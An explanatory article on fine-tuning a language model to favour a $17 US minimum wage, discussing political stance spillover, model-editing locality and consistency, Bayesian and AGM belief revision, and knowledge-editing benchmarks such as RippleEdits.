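# Changing one opinion in a language model: confinement and belief coherence

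## Background: changing one opinion and leaving the rest alone

Suppose a developer wants a language model to favour a higher minimum wage in the United States, and to change in no other way. The model currently sets out both sides of the issue and declines to choose. The developer is content with its answers on other subjects, such as cooking, contract law and immigration. A modest amount of extra training can change an opinion like this. It is harder to say whether the model's other opinions will stay the same, and whether they should. These questions belong partly to machine learning and partly to the philosophy of belief revision, which deals with what else a reasoner ought to change on accepting something new.

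The opinion needs to specify a wage. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and Congress has not raised it since 2009 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A Senate bill from Bernie Sanders would set it at $17, and one from Chris Murphy would set it at $25. Murphy also cosponsors the $17 bill, so even one senator's support for "a higher minimum wage" could mean either figure. In this example, the developer chooses $17.

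### Fine-tuning and editing

The usual tool is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, determine how probable each possible next token is. The developer writes questions and pairs each with the answer the model should give. For example, the developer might pair "Should Congress raise the federal minimum wage?" with a paragraph in favour of $17. A training program measures how improbable the model makes that paragraph, then shifts the weights a little to make it more probable. It repeats this over the whole set a few times. The set can be small. To imitate what a commercial user might do, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used 50 to 200 questions and answers per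 set and four passes through each.

Model editing has the narrower aim of changing individual facts. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and an edit replaces the object. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii), which an editor might change to the false (Barack Obama, born in, Kenya). Some methods locate the weights that seem to hold the fact and alter only those. Others leave the weights unchanged, store the new fact outside the model and retrieve it when a question requires it.

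An editor can also use fine-tuning, so the tools overlap, but the targets differ. A birthplace has one correct value, which a short question can elicit. An opinion on the minimum wage comes in degrees and shows in the answers to dozens of questions, such as whether $7.25 is too low, whether small firms would suffer, and how a senator should vote. It isn't contained in a single sentence that an editor could overwrite.

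Neither tool by itself determines how the model answers questions that the examples leave out. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, explain why in terms of identifiability, which means whether the data are enough to single out one model. Training scores the model only on prompts in the data. A prompt z outside the data has probability p(z) = 0, so the model's answer to z does not affect the score. Many models, even infinitely many, can therefore fit the examples perfectly and still give different answers to z. Which of these models training produces depends on what Ye and colleagues call inductive biases, which are properties of the original model and of the method used to change it.

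They make this argument about facts, but it doesn't depend on the examples being factual. Two models could both reproduce the developer's 200 answers word for word, and so get the same training score, even if one otherwise answers as it did before and the other has also moved left on policing, immigration and taxes. A developer who wants the first model has to do something more, such as adding the model's old answers on other topics to the training data. Covering more questions this way takes more data and computing time, as Ye and colleagues point out, and no set of examples covers every question a user might ask.

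### Stance, confinement and spillover

A stance is the position that a model expresses in its answers on one political or moral issue, whether or not the model believes anything. Researchers measure stance by scoring those answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, asked a model many questions on a topic, had a second model label each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), and combined the labels into a number between −1 and 1.

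Confinement means changing a model's stance on one issue while its stances on all other issues stay the same. Zhang and colleagues describe almost the same aim, adjusting a stance "without affecting unrelated topics". Spillover occurs when stances shift on issues that the training data did not cover. Graham and colleagues, among others, have found it after political fine-tuning. Complete confinement means there is no spillover.

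It is difficult to decide which opinions count as "unrelated". Zhang and colleagues sort opinions by topic. Their training data covers six topics (crime, economy, gender, immigration, race and science), and they count any change on a topic other than the trained one as unintended. This rule is workable for an experiment, but it is coarse. It groups the minimum wage with every other economic policy, so a developer who wants to change only the model's opinion on the minimum wage would need narrower categories. It also doesn't account for whether a view on one topic supports a view on another.

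### Two goals that can conflict

Researchers who edit facts in language models met the same difficulty earlier and split it into two goals. Locality means that nothing outside the target changes, and consistency means that the model also updates whatever follows from the change. Ren and colleagues call consistency "portability", and Ye and colleagues count it under generalization. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) already tested for both goals, checking whether changing one belief correctly changes the beliefs it entails and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones.

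Sometimes the two goals apply to different questions. One set of test questions in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) concerns the country where jazz began. Suppose an editor changes the model's answer to a different country. The model should then name the new country when asked where the music played by Hamid Drake, a jazz drummer, began, but it should still say that he plays jazz.

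*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister. Consistency then requires the model to answer "Akshata Murty" when asked who is married to the prime minister, and locality requires it to keep Jeremy Hunt as Chancellor of the Exchequer. But British prime ministers choose their chancellors, and a new prime minister often appoints a new one. Sunak happened to keep Hunt, but someone who knew only that the prime minister had changed would have good reason to be less sure who the chancellor was.

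Ren and colleagues write both goals as scores, which makes it plain where the conflict comes from. Let f be the model before the change and g the model after it. For locality they take a set O of questions unrelated to the edit and compute the share for which

g(x) = f(x).

For portability they take a set D of questions whose answers depend on the edit, each with the answer y that ought to follow, and compute the share for which

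g(x) = y.

A model can get full marks on both scores as long as everyone agrees which set each question belongs to. If they disagree about a question whose old answer f(x) differs from y, no answer can satisfy both equations, so any answer will fail on one of the two scores.

Wage subsidies are a question of this kind in the minimum-wage case. *The Wage Subsidy*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, uses the term strictly, to mean public money added to low-paid workers' paychecks for every hour they work. Many people also use it for the earned income tax credit, a yearly payment through the tax system to low-income families with earnings. Suppose the model was lukewarm about such schemes before the fine-tuning and favours expanding them afterwards, although none of the 200 examples mentioned them. This change is a fault under locality, but it may be a success under consistency,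 provided that more support for subsidies really does follow from support for a $17 minimum wage.

### Three kinds of link

Whether it follows depends on how the two views bear on each other, and views can do so in three ways.

Two views have a logical link when one entails or contradicts the other. "Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $17" contradicts "Congress should leave it at $7.25", and it entails that there should be a federal minimum wage. If the model endorses the $17 floor but also agrees that government should leave wages entirely to the market, it contradicts itself. Few people would want the model to keep its old answer about the market for the sake of locality.

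An evidential link exists between two views when one makes the other more or less likely to be right without settling it. Views on the minimum wage and wage subsidies are linked in this way, but economists disagree about whether favouring a higher minimum wage is a reason for or against favouring subsidies. *The EITC and minimum wage work together to reduce poverty*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a labour-leaning think tank, argues that a tax credit for people in work draws more people into the labour market, where they compete for the same jobs. Employers can then pay less, so part of the public money ends up with them. A minimum wage stops pay from falling, so workers keep more of the credit. On this reasoning, a model that comes to favour a higher minimum wage has more reason than before to favour the credit.

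Economists at Cornell and the University of Chicago argue the opposite in IZA World of Labor's *The minimum wage versus the earned income tax credit for reducing poverty*. They argue that most workers who gain from a higher minimum wage do not live in poor families, that some workers in poor families will lose their jobs, and that the tax credit gets the same income to the working poor at far lower cost. They treat the two policies as competitors, so someone who accepted that framing but came to think the minimum wage works better would have less reason to expand the credit.

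So how the model's view on wage subsidies should change depends on why it favours the $17 floor, and the training examples may not supply a reason. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out that rational conclusions depend on background beliefs, so two reasoners can accept the same new information and properly draw different conclusions from it. They also show that such links are hard to quantify even on non-political questions. A person who learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should revise their estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how far. On wage subsidies, people also disagree about the direction of the change. The usual measure, a score that labels answers left or right, could easily miss a change of view on subsidies because the Manhattan Institute and the Economic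 Policy Institute both favour topping up low pay.

Whether a model that now favours a $17 minimum wage should also lower its estimate of job losses depends on what the new stance reflects. IZA World of Labor cites a 2019 forecast by the US Congressional Budget Office that a $15 minimum would eliminate about 1.3 million jobs, with a two-thirds chance that the loss would be between close to zero and 3.7 million. If the new stance amounts to learning that a higher minimum wage is good policy, the model should lower its estimate somewhat, since small job losses are one of the things that would make it good policy. If the new stance reflects a change of values, such as giving more weight to the pay of those who keep their jobs, the model has no reason to change its estimate.

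Two views have an associative link when the same people often hold both but neither supports the other. In the United States, people who support a higher minimum wage also tend to support stricter gun laws. Sanders's bill has 33 Democratic cosponsors, and their party mostly wants both. But whether a dishwasher in Ohio should earn more has no bearing on whether rifle buyers should face background checks. Language models learn from text written by people, in which the two views appear together, so training a model on one view could plausibly shift the other. One could defend that shift by arguing that both views rest on a willingness to let government regulate, which would make the link partly evidential. This argument has some force, but it holds only if the model favours a higher minimum wage for that reason, and most arguments for a higher minimum wage are about pay and poverty.

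These distinctions identify legitimate updating, the part of spillover that is justified by logical or evidential links to the changed view. They also separate two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether a confined opinion is incoherent, meaning that if every other stance stays the same, the model ends up with contradictions or with degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. The second is how much of the spillover that researchers observe is legitimate updating. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Leaving the model's view on wage subsidies unchanged may break no rule, which a small probability calculation can check. Even if coherence does require some movement on subsidies, that doesn't justify movement on guns.

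### Why a developer might want confinement, and why not

The most obvious reason to want confinement is predictability. A developer who has tested a model on thousands of questions can keep relying on the results only if the answers haven't changed since. If a change to the model's stance on the minimum wage is confined, the developer needs to retest only that topic; otherwise every earlier result is in doubt, including results on topics nobody would think to check again.

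Another reason to confine the change is to keep the model politically neutral on other issues, which some vendors' contracts may require. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, directed federal agencies to write "ideological neutrality" into new contracts for language models, with an exemption for national security systems. Under this principle, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of bias tests and, if a vendor did not develop the model itself, for disclosure of any fine-tuning it added. An openly declared stance on the minimum wage might fall under the exception for judgments users can see. If training in that stance also shifted the model's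 views on immigration, it is less clear how the principle would apply, because nobody intended the shift and users could not see it, but a bias test might well detect it.

Anthropic gives two reasons for wanting its Claude models to be politically even-handed in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It holds that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence, and it wants people across the political spectrum to be able to trust Claude. It still lets customers who build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A labour organisation might want the combination in the opening case, with one declared position on pay and even-handed answers about everything else.

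The argument against confinement is that a model should be able to use a view it has adopted. Suppose a legislative aide asks the model to design a package against low pay. The model recommends a $17 minimum wage, because the developer trained it to, but sizes the tax credit as though the minimum were still $7.25, because the developer kept its answers on tax credits unchanged. Each answer might pass a test by itself, but together they are bad advice, and the aide would have been better off with a model whose opinions had changed together.

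How serious this is depends on whether a language model is more like a database or an agent, a contrast drawn by Hase and colleagues. If it resembles a database, it stores what people put into it, and the people who maintain it are responsible for any inconsistency. A developer can then confine the opinion and correct the tax-credit answers by hand. If it resembles an agent, whose later training has given it a tendency to answer truthfully and consistently, it should revise its related views itself, and a method that blocks the revision damages something useful. Hase and colleagues thought it was unknown how well the models of 2024 fitted either description. They also observe that even a rational agent does not work out every consequence of what it learns, because that would leave no time for anything else. If a model resembles an agent, then, it is tolerable for a few related views to stay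 unchanged for a while, but it is a more serious defect if the model never connects its new view on the minimum wage with anything else.

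## What coherence requires when one policy opinion changes

A calculation with two opinions shows whether a model could change its opinion on the minimum wage, leave its opinion on wage subsidies alone and still be coherent. Let A be the view that Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $17, and B the view that Congress should expand the earned income tax credit. The model holds each view with some credence, a degree of belief from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). Suppose that its credence in A was 0.2 before the fine-tuning, although its answers were even-handed, and that the fine-tuning raises it to 0.9.

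How the model's credence in B should change depends on how the model connects A and B. For example, its credence in B might be 0.8 supposing A is right and 0.3 supposing A is wrong. Someone who accepts the Economic Policy Institute's argument that a wage floor stops employers from pocketing the credit might have credences like these. The figures are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values.

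### Freezing the linked opinion

By the law of total probability, the credence in B is an average of those two conditional credences, weighted by how likely A is to be right or wrong:

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A).

This comes to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40 before the fine-tuning and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75 afterwards. The model has gone from mild doubt about a bigger tax credit to fairly firm support. For someone who sees the two policies as rivals, and so has the two conditional credences swapped, the same calculation lowers the credence in B from 0.70 to 0.35.

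Now suppose the developer confines the change and freezes B at 0.40. If P(B given not-A) also stays at 0.3, then

0.40 = P(B given A) × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1,

and P(B given A) has to be 0.37 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.41. It used to be 0.8. The table gives the credence in each combination of the two views.

| Combination | Before | After, B free to move | After, B frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right, B right | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
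| A right, B wrong | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| A wrong, B right | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A wrong, B wrong | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Every column adds up to 1 and has no negative entries, which is all the probability rules require, so the model with the frozen opinion is coherent. But it used to rate a bigger tax credit as very probably right if a $17 minimum wage was right. It now rates the credit as more likely to be wrong in that case, though none of the developer's examples argued for this. A test with separate questions about the two policies would miss this change, because the answer on tax credits is the same as before. The change would show only when someone asked about both together, as the legislative aide with the low-pay package would.

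If P(B) stays fixed, P(B given A) can't coherently stay near 0.8, even if P(B given not-A) also changes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives the limits on the probability that two propositions are both true when only their separate probabilities are known. It can't be lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 or higher than the smaller of P(A) and P(B). Here the limits are 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing them by P(A), which is 0.9, puts P(B given A) between 0.33 and 0.44.

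A developer could hold every other opinion fixed at once in the same way, by keeping the model's old credence in each combination of its other opinions and giving A a credence of 0.9 within each combination. The result obeys the probability rules and leaves every other credence unchanged, provided that none of those combinations logically settles whether A is right. Complete confinement can therefore be coherent. But this method makes A independent of the model's other opinions, so if the model later became certain that the $17 minimum wage was right or wrong, none of them would change.

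Logical links leave the developer much less freedom. If A entails B, then B can't be less likely than A. With P(A) at 0.9, P(B) must be at least 0.9, so the developer can't keep it at 0.40. A person with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.40 in B would accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. They would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is right, and for 40 cents they would sell a ticket on which they owe $1 if B is right. That leaves them 50 cents down, and they can't recover it, because B is right whenever A is, so they owe $1 on the B ticket whenever they win $1 on the A ticket.

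Freezing the credence of a view that A entails is incoherent only if that credence is below A's new one. If A rises to 0.9, a model that already gave 0.95 to the view that there should be a federal minimum wage, which A entails, can leave that credence unchanged. The view that Congress should leave the minimum at $7.25 contradicts A, so its credence can then be at most 0.1.

### Jeffrey's rule and the assumption behind it

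The move from 0.40 to 0.75 is an example of Jeffrey conditioning, a rule for revising credences when experience makes a proposition more or less likely without making it certain. Bayes's rule, which is more familiar, covers only the case in which the credence rises to 1. Jeffrey illustrates his rule with a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and thinks the two about equally likely. After hearing the voice, the listener is about 90% sure that it is Gielgud but can't say exactly what in the sound was decisive. The listener also thinks that the reader very probably loved the actress Vivien Leigh if he is Olivier, and probably didn't if he is Gielgud. The sound of the voice doesn't bear on either of those judgments, so both stay the same. The credence that the reader loved Leigh falls only because the reader is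 now more likely to be Gielgud.

The assumption that the conditional credences stay the same is called rigidity. According to Jeffrey, his rule gives the right result if and only if rigidity holds. Coherence is a weaker requirement. It applies to the old credences and the new ones separately, so the conditional credences can change in between without breaking any rule of probability. Freezing B at 0.40 breaks rigidity, because P(B given A) falls from 0.8 to 0.41, but it doesn't break coherence. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) show that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with the aim of making credences as accurate as possible unless one assumes rigidity.

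There is still a good reason to treat rigidity as the normal case. *A Unified Characterization of Belief Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2014) derives Jeffrey's rule from two requirements: the new credences must fit what the reasoner has learnt, and nothing on which the new information is "silent" may change. Whether the second requirement supports locality depends on what "silent" means. Suppose the new information is silent on a credence if it is compatible with any value of that credence. Then a credence of 0.9 in A is silent on B, so B should stay at 0.40. It is also silent on P(B given A) and P(B given not-A), so those should stay at 0.8 and 0.3. But those two values now give B a credence of 0.75, so all three can't stay the same. Dietrich and colleagues prove more generally that with three or more possibilities, no rule for learning new probabilities can preserve everything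 that the input leaves open in this loose sense.

They therefore adopt a stricter test, under which an input has no bearing on a quantity only if that quantity could still take any value once all the independent parts of the reasoner's beliefs are fixed. In their example, there is a 90% probability that Richard has gone out, and he may be wearing a jacket. On its own, the 90% allows any probability that he is wearing the jacket. But if he is certain to be out whenever he wears it, that probability can't exceed 90%, so the information bears on the jacket indirectly. In the same way, a credence of 0.9 in A bears indirectly on B, but it leaves P(B given A) free to take any value. Under the stricter test, Jeffrey's rule is the only one that meets both requirements.

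On this account, a reasoner should keep the link fixed and let the linked opinion change. A locality score instead rewards an unchanged answer on tax credits, regardless of what happens to the link. The result assumes that the input concerns only A. If the developer adds the model's old answers on tax credits to the training data, the model must also learn to keep B at 0.40, so the link has to change.

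### When the link should change too

A reasoner sometimes has good grounds for breaking rigidity, most directly when it learns something about the link itself. Dietrich and colleagues also characterise a rule for learning new conditional probabilities, such as a 90% chance of rain given a rainy forecast, which they call Adams's rule after the logician Ernest Adams. Suppose the model learns that employers would keep most of a bigger tax credit even with a $17 floor in place. Under Adams's rule, P(B given A) falls and the credence in A stays the same. If the model first raises A to 0.9 and then lowers P(B given A) to 0.41, B goes from 0.40 to 0.75 and back to 0.40. Freezing B thus has the same effect as teaching the model about the minimum wage and then giving it evidence against the link, although the developer has supplied no such evidence.

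Bradley (2005) argues in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* that a change of belief can also be a reason to revise a link. For example, someone might come to support the $17 minimum wage after reading that it alone would lift most low-paid families out of poverty. They would then have less reason to think that a bigger tax credit should go with it.

The case that matters most for confinement is an opinion with a reason of its own. Suppose a president won an election on a promise of exactly $17. The model still gives only 0.2 to the view that $17 is right on its merits, but it thinks Congress should honour such a promise unless the harm would be serious. It gives 0.7 to $17 being right only because of the promise, and 0.1 to its being wrong even so. Its credence in A is now 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The promise has no bearing on tax credits, so the credence in B is still 0.8 if $17 is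 right on its merits and 0.3 if it isn't. That gives

P(B) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.40.

P(B given A) is now (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.41, the same value that freezing B required. These numbers are correct for a model that adopted the opinion for this reason, although they looked like unexplained damage to the link.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, responds to the claim that conditioning leaves no room to revise a judgment when the reasons for it later turn out to be bad. He attributes the problem to using Jeffrey's rule on a division of the possibilities for which rigidity clearly fails. Dividing the possibilities into A and not-A in the promise case is the same mistake. Rigidity holds if one divides them by whether $17 is right on its merits. The credences are still 0.2 and 0.8, so the rule leaves B at 0.40.

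### What must go and what may stay

Degrees of belief are only part of the matter, since a model also asserts some things outright and rejects others. The standard theory of how to revise outright beliefs comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), and its name, AGM, from their initials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out. A reasoner's beliefs form a set of sentences that already includes everything that follows logically from them. No real reasoner has worked out so much, and the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading the set as what the reasoner is committed to believing. When the reasoner accepts a new sentence A, the revised set has to meet several conditions, including these:

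- Success: it contains A.
- Consistency: it contains no contradiction, unless A contradicts itself.
- Closure: it contains everything that follows from it.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, A and whatever follows from these together.
- Vacuity: if A does not contradict the old beliefs, all of them stay.

In this list, consistency means only freedom from contradiction. The editing goal of the same name, updating whatever follows from the change, corresponds more closely to closure. Inclusion and vacuity, along with the theory's general aim of giving up no more than necessary, correspond to locality. AGM therefore includes both editing goals and ranks consistency above locality. The reasoner must accept A, avoid contradiction and accept the consequences. It may keep an old belief only if that belief is compatible with these requirements, however many others it has to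 give up. Scoring locality and consistency separately does not rank them.

AGM requires little change in the minimum-wage example. If the model took no side before, A contradicts none of its old opinions, so they all stay, and the model adds only what A and those opinions jointly entail. Suppose it already believed that if Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17, Congress should also expand the tax credit. It must now support the expansion. If it merely thought the connection likely, the probability calculation is needed, because AGM covers only full belief, as Hase and colleagues note. If the model took no side on gun laws and now favours stricter ones, it violates AGM's inclusion requirement, because A and its old opinions do not jointly entail the new belief.

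Trying to preserve as many beliefs as possible can also preserve unsupported ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. On learning that the book is a novel, the reader stops believing that she had any children, but later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under recovery, the most debated condition in AGM, restoring a belief brings back everything that was given up with it. The reader would then believe in the son and the daughter again, although the only evidence for them was a novel. Similarly, a model's old opinion can lose its support without anything contradicting it, and a locality score would still reward the model for keeping it.

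Confinement has a closer relative in screened revision, which David Makinson, one of the three originators of AGM, proposed in 1997. In screened revision, the reasoner accepts a new belief only if it is compatible with a set of core beliefs, and then revises without removing any of them. A developer who freezes every other stance treats those stances as core beliefs but doesn't let the model reject the new one. If one frozen stance is that government should leave wages entirely to the market, screened revision would reject the $17 minimum wage, while training the model to hold both views would leave it with a contradiction.

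### Choosing which belief to give up

When a new opinion conflicts with old ones, there is often more than one way to restore consistency. Suppose the model believed that a $17 minimum wage would eliminate many jobs, and also that Congress should never adopt a policy that eliminates many jobs. Together these beliefs rule out the new opinion, A. To accept A consistently, the model must drop at least one of them, and dropping either is enough.

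The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described the same situation in science with their picture of a web of belief. A hypothesis usually yields a prediction only when combined with other beliefs, such as the belief that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, at least one of these beliefs has to change, but not necessarily the hypothesis (lecture notes, *Quine and Ullian, C3 and C4*). Beliefs at the core of the web are harder to overturn than those at the edge, though any of them may eventually be overturned.

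The AGM counterpart is epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The least entrenched beliefs are given up first, so a scientist would normally give up a belief about a single fact before a law of nature. By this standard, the model should give up its job forecast, which concerns one policy, and keep its rule about policies that reduce employment, which may also support its opinions on tariffs and environmental regulation. That choice would also confine the change better. But a belief can support many others and still be poorly founded. If the forecast rests on good evidence and the rule on very little, it is more reasonable to soften the rule, even though more opinions will then change.

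The right revision also depends on how a reasoner's beliefs depend on one another, which the reasoner's answers alone may not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently, while Bob believes Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. Before the news, they would have given the same answers to a questionnaire about the party and Ms Smith. Similarly, coherence could require two language models that give identical answers before fine-tuning to give different answers afterwards.

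### Facts, values and exceptions

The job forecast is a factual premise about what the policy would do, and the rule against policies that eliminate many jobs is a value premise about what matters and how much. Most policy opinions rest on both kinds of premise, and which other opinions should change depends on which premise has changed.

If the factual premise has changed, the model expects a $17 minimum wage to eliminate few jobs. It should probably also expect fewer job losses from state minimum wages and view them more favorably. It has no new reason to give low pay more weight, so its views on inheritance tax should not change. Its support for a bigger tax credit might even fall. One argument for the credit is that it helps poor families without eliminating jobs, and that advantage shrinks if the minimum wage eliminates few jobs too.

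If the value premise has changed, the forecast stays the same, but the model now accepts some job losses in exchange for higher pay. It should then also be more supportive of union agreements that involve the same trade-off. If the change also reflects greater concern for low earners in general, its support for the tax credit should rise. The same opinion about $17 can therefore justify less support for the credit, more support or, in the case of the election promise, no change.

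Calling one of a model's opinions an exception doesn't justify it unless the reason for it is limited to that case. A promise of $17 justifies very little besides $17, whereas "low-paid workers deserve more" also justifies giving a cashier more money through the tax system.

When the training examples leave the reason unclear, which Hase and colleagues call the problem of missing context, a reasoner should average over the possible explanations. Suppose the model considers two explanations equally likely. Either $17 is right on its merits and the old link still holds, or $17 is an exception like the promise. The model's credence in B would be 0.75 under the first explanation and 0.40 under the second, so it should settle at about 0.58. A partial shift can therefore be correct, but an evaluator who expected 0.40 would see it as a failure of locality, and one who expected 0.75 would see it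 as a failure of consistency.

### If political opinions are preferences

The calculations so far treat "Congress should raise the minimum wage to $17" as a claim that can be right or wrong. One could object that political opinions are not beliefs. Perhaps favouring the $17 minimum wage is more like wanting a bill to pass, or approving of it. The figure of 0.9 would then measure how strongly the model favours the policy, and the probability rules would not apply to it. The betting argument would also be weaker, because no event could settle a bet on what Congress should do. This objection is separate from whether coherence norms apply to language models at all, which is the subject of *Are language models rational?* (2024).

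The objection does not apply to the factual premises. A forecast of job losses and an estimate of how many poor families would gain are beliefs on any view. Preferences must also be consistent with one another. Anyone who prefers a $17 minimum wage to a $12 one, and $12 to $7.25, should prefer $17 to $7.25.

Preferences constrain credences as well. In Jeffrey's theory, someone who wants two things equally, and would mind missing either of them equally, must think them equally likely. This follows from the way the theory values a situation whose outcome is still open. For a minimum-wage bill the value is

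V(open) = P(passes) × V(passes) + P(fails) × V(fails).

Suppose V(open) is 0 and the bill has a 0.2 chance of passing. If passing is worth 4, failing must be worth −1, because 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. If fine-tuning doubles the value of passing to 8 without changing the forecast or the zero point, failing must then be worth −2. The model's values would be inconsistent if failing were still worth −1, even if its preference for the bill is not a belief about what is right.

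These conditions still allow a model that prefers the $17 minimum wage to have any preference about the tax credit, including one that depends on what the minimum wage is. Pressure to change that preference comes from a purpose the two policies share. Suppose the model favours $17 because its goal is for low earners to have more money, and it believes that a bigger credit would also give them more money. If it still doesn't favour the credit, it needs a reason, such as the cost to taxpayers. Without one, it is failing to favour a means to its own goal. This connection resembles an evidential link, and a similar question arises about whether it should stay fixed. Bradley also applies his account of changing conditional beliefs to changes in preference.

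The objection is strongest for opinions that have no reasons behind them. If favouring a $17 minimum wage were like a taste for tea, the model could change that opinion alone without making its opinions incoherent. But the developer's 200 examples contain whole paragraphs in favour of $17. If those paragraphs argue from low pay and poverty, the model has learnt to assert premises that apply well beyond the minimum wage.

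## Factual edits: which linked facts should change and which should stay

Whether a model should change its view on tax credits depends on how it connects them with the minimum wage, and people disagree about that connection. It is often easier to decide which linked facts should change after a factual edit. Suppose a language model finished training while Joe Biden was president, and an editor updates it so that the president is Donald Trump. The first lady should change from Jill Biden to Melania Trump, but the capital should still be Washington and the currency the dollar. Democrats and Republicans would agree on these answers, so a researcher can mark each of the edited model's answers right or wrong.

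### Making and scoring an edit

Written as a subject, a relation and a new object, the edit is (United States, president, Donald Trump). Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, build on a widely used way of putting such an edit into a model's weights, in which the editor treats one weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The key, k, is a list of numbers that represents the subject. Multiplying it by W gives the value, v, another list of numbers, which represents the relation and the object. The editor works out a new value v* that makes the model name the new object, and then finds an adjustment Δ to the matrix such that

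(W + Δ)k = v*.

In one example, the edit changes the developer of the Chrome browser from Google to Apple. The key comes from "rome", the last token of the browser's name.

Questions about the president, the capital and the currency all mention the United States, so they probably have similar keys, and editing one answer could easily disturb the others. AlphaEdit, which Park and colleagues treat as the strongest competing method, limits the damage by choosing Δ so that it has almost no effect on keys taken from knowledge unrelated to the edit.

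Researchers usually report three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object when prompted for it. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of the prompt. Specificity, a form of locality, is the share of questions about other subjects that the model still answers correctly.

The specificity score depends heavily on what counts as a success. Under the older, lenient criterion, the model only has to rate the correct answer as more probable than the object that the edit introduced. A model asked who leads France passes if it rates Emmanuel Macron above Donald Trump, even if it rates someone else above both. Under the stricter criterion, the model has to produce the correct answer. Park and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, AlphaEdit scored 72.7% on the lenient criterion and 31.0% on the strict one. A similarly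 lenient test of whether a model's other opinions have stayed the same could miss a lot of spillover.

### Testing the facts that follow

None of these scores covers the first lady. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a test that does. They use "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria:

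- Logical generalisation: the model accepts what follows from the edit by a rule about the relation. If a new fact makes someone the singer Prince's brother, then Prince is also that person's brother.
- Compositionality I: the model can combine the edit with a fact about the new object. The wife of the US president is now Melania Trump.
- Compositionality II: the model can reach the edit from another subject. The president of the country where Ford has its headquarters is now Donald Trump.
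- Subject aliasing: the edit also holds when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "the USA".
- Preservation: if a relation can have several objects, adding one leaves the others in place. Prince keeps his sister Tyka Nelson when he gains a brother.
- Relation specificity: other facts about the subject stay the same if they don't depend on the edit. The capital and the currency belong here.

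To decide which facts depend on an edit, Cohen and colleagues took 54 relations and listed by hand the other relations that depend on each one. The list for "mother", for example, includes brothers, sisters, aunts and uncles. For each relation on a list, they also wrote a rule for working out the answer that the edited model should give. Answers for relations not on the list should stay the same. A program then applied the rules to Wikidata, a public database of facts, to produce the questions.

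The benchmark contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. The abstract rounds the total up to 5,000 edits. The researchers scored a model only on edits that succeeded and on questions it could answer before the edit, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain a low score.

Three methods that change weights, MEND, ROME and MEMIT, had average accuracies between 38% and 66%. Editing in context did best. It leaves the weights unchanged and starts the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On edits about popular subjects, LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 57.2% on logical generalisation with this method, compared with 22.0% with ROME. Relation specificity also rose, from 20.6% to 78.0%. Editing in context therefore updated linked facts better and also preserved more of the facts that should stay.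 This is probably because the model can process the new fact and the question together and infer whether one affects the other, whereas a change to the weights has to alter the right stored answers in advance.

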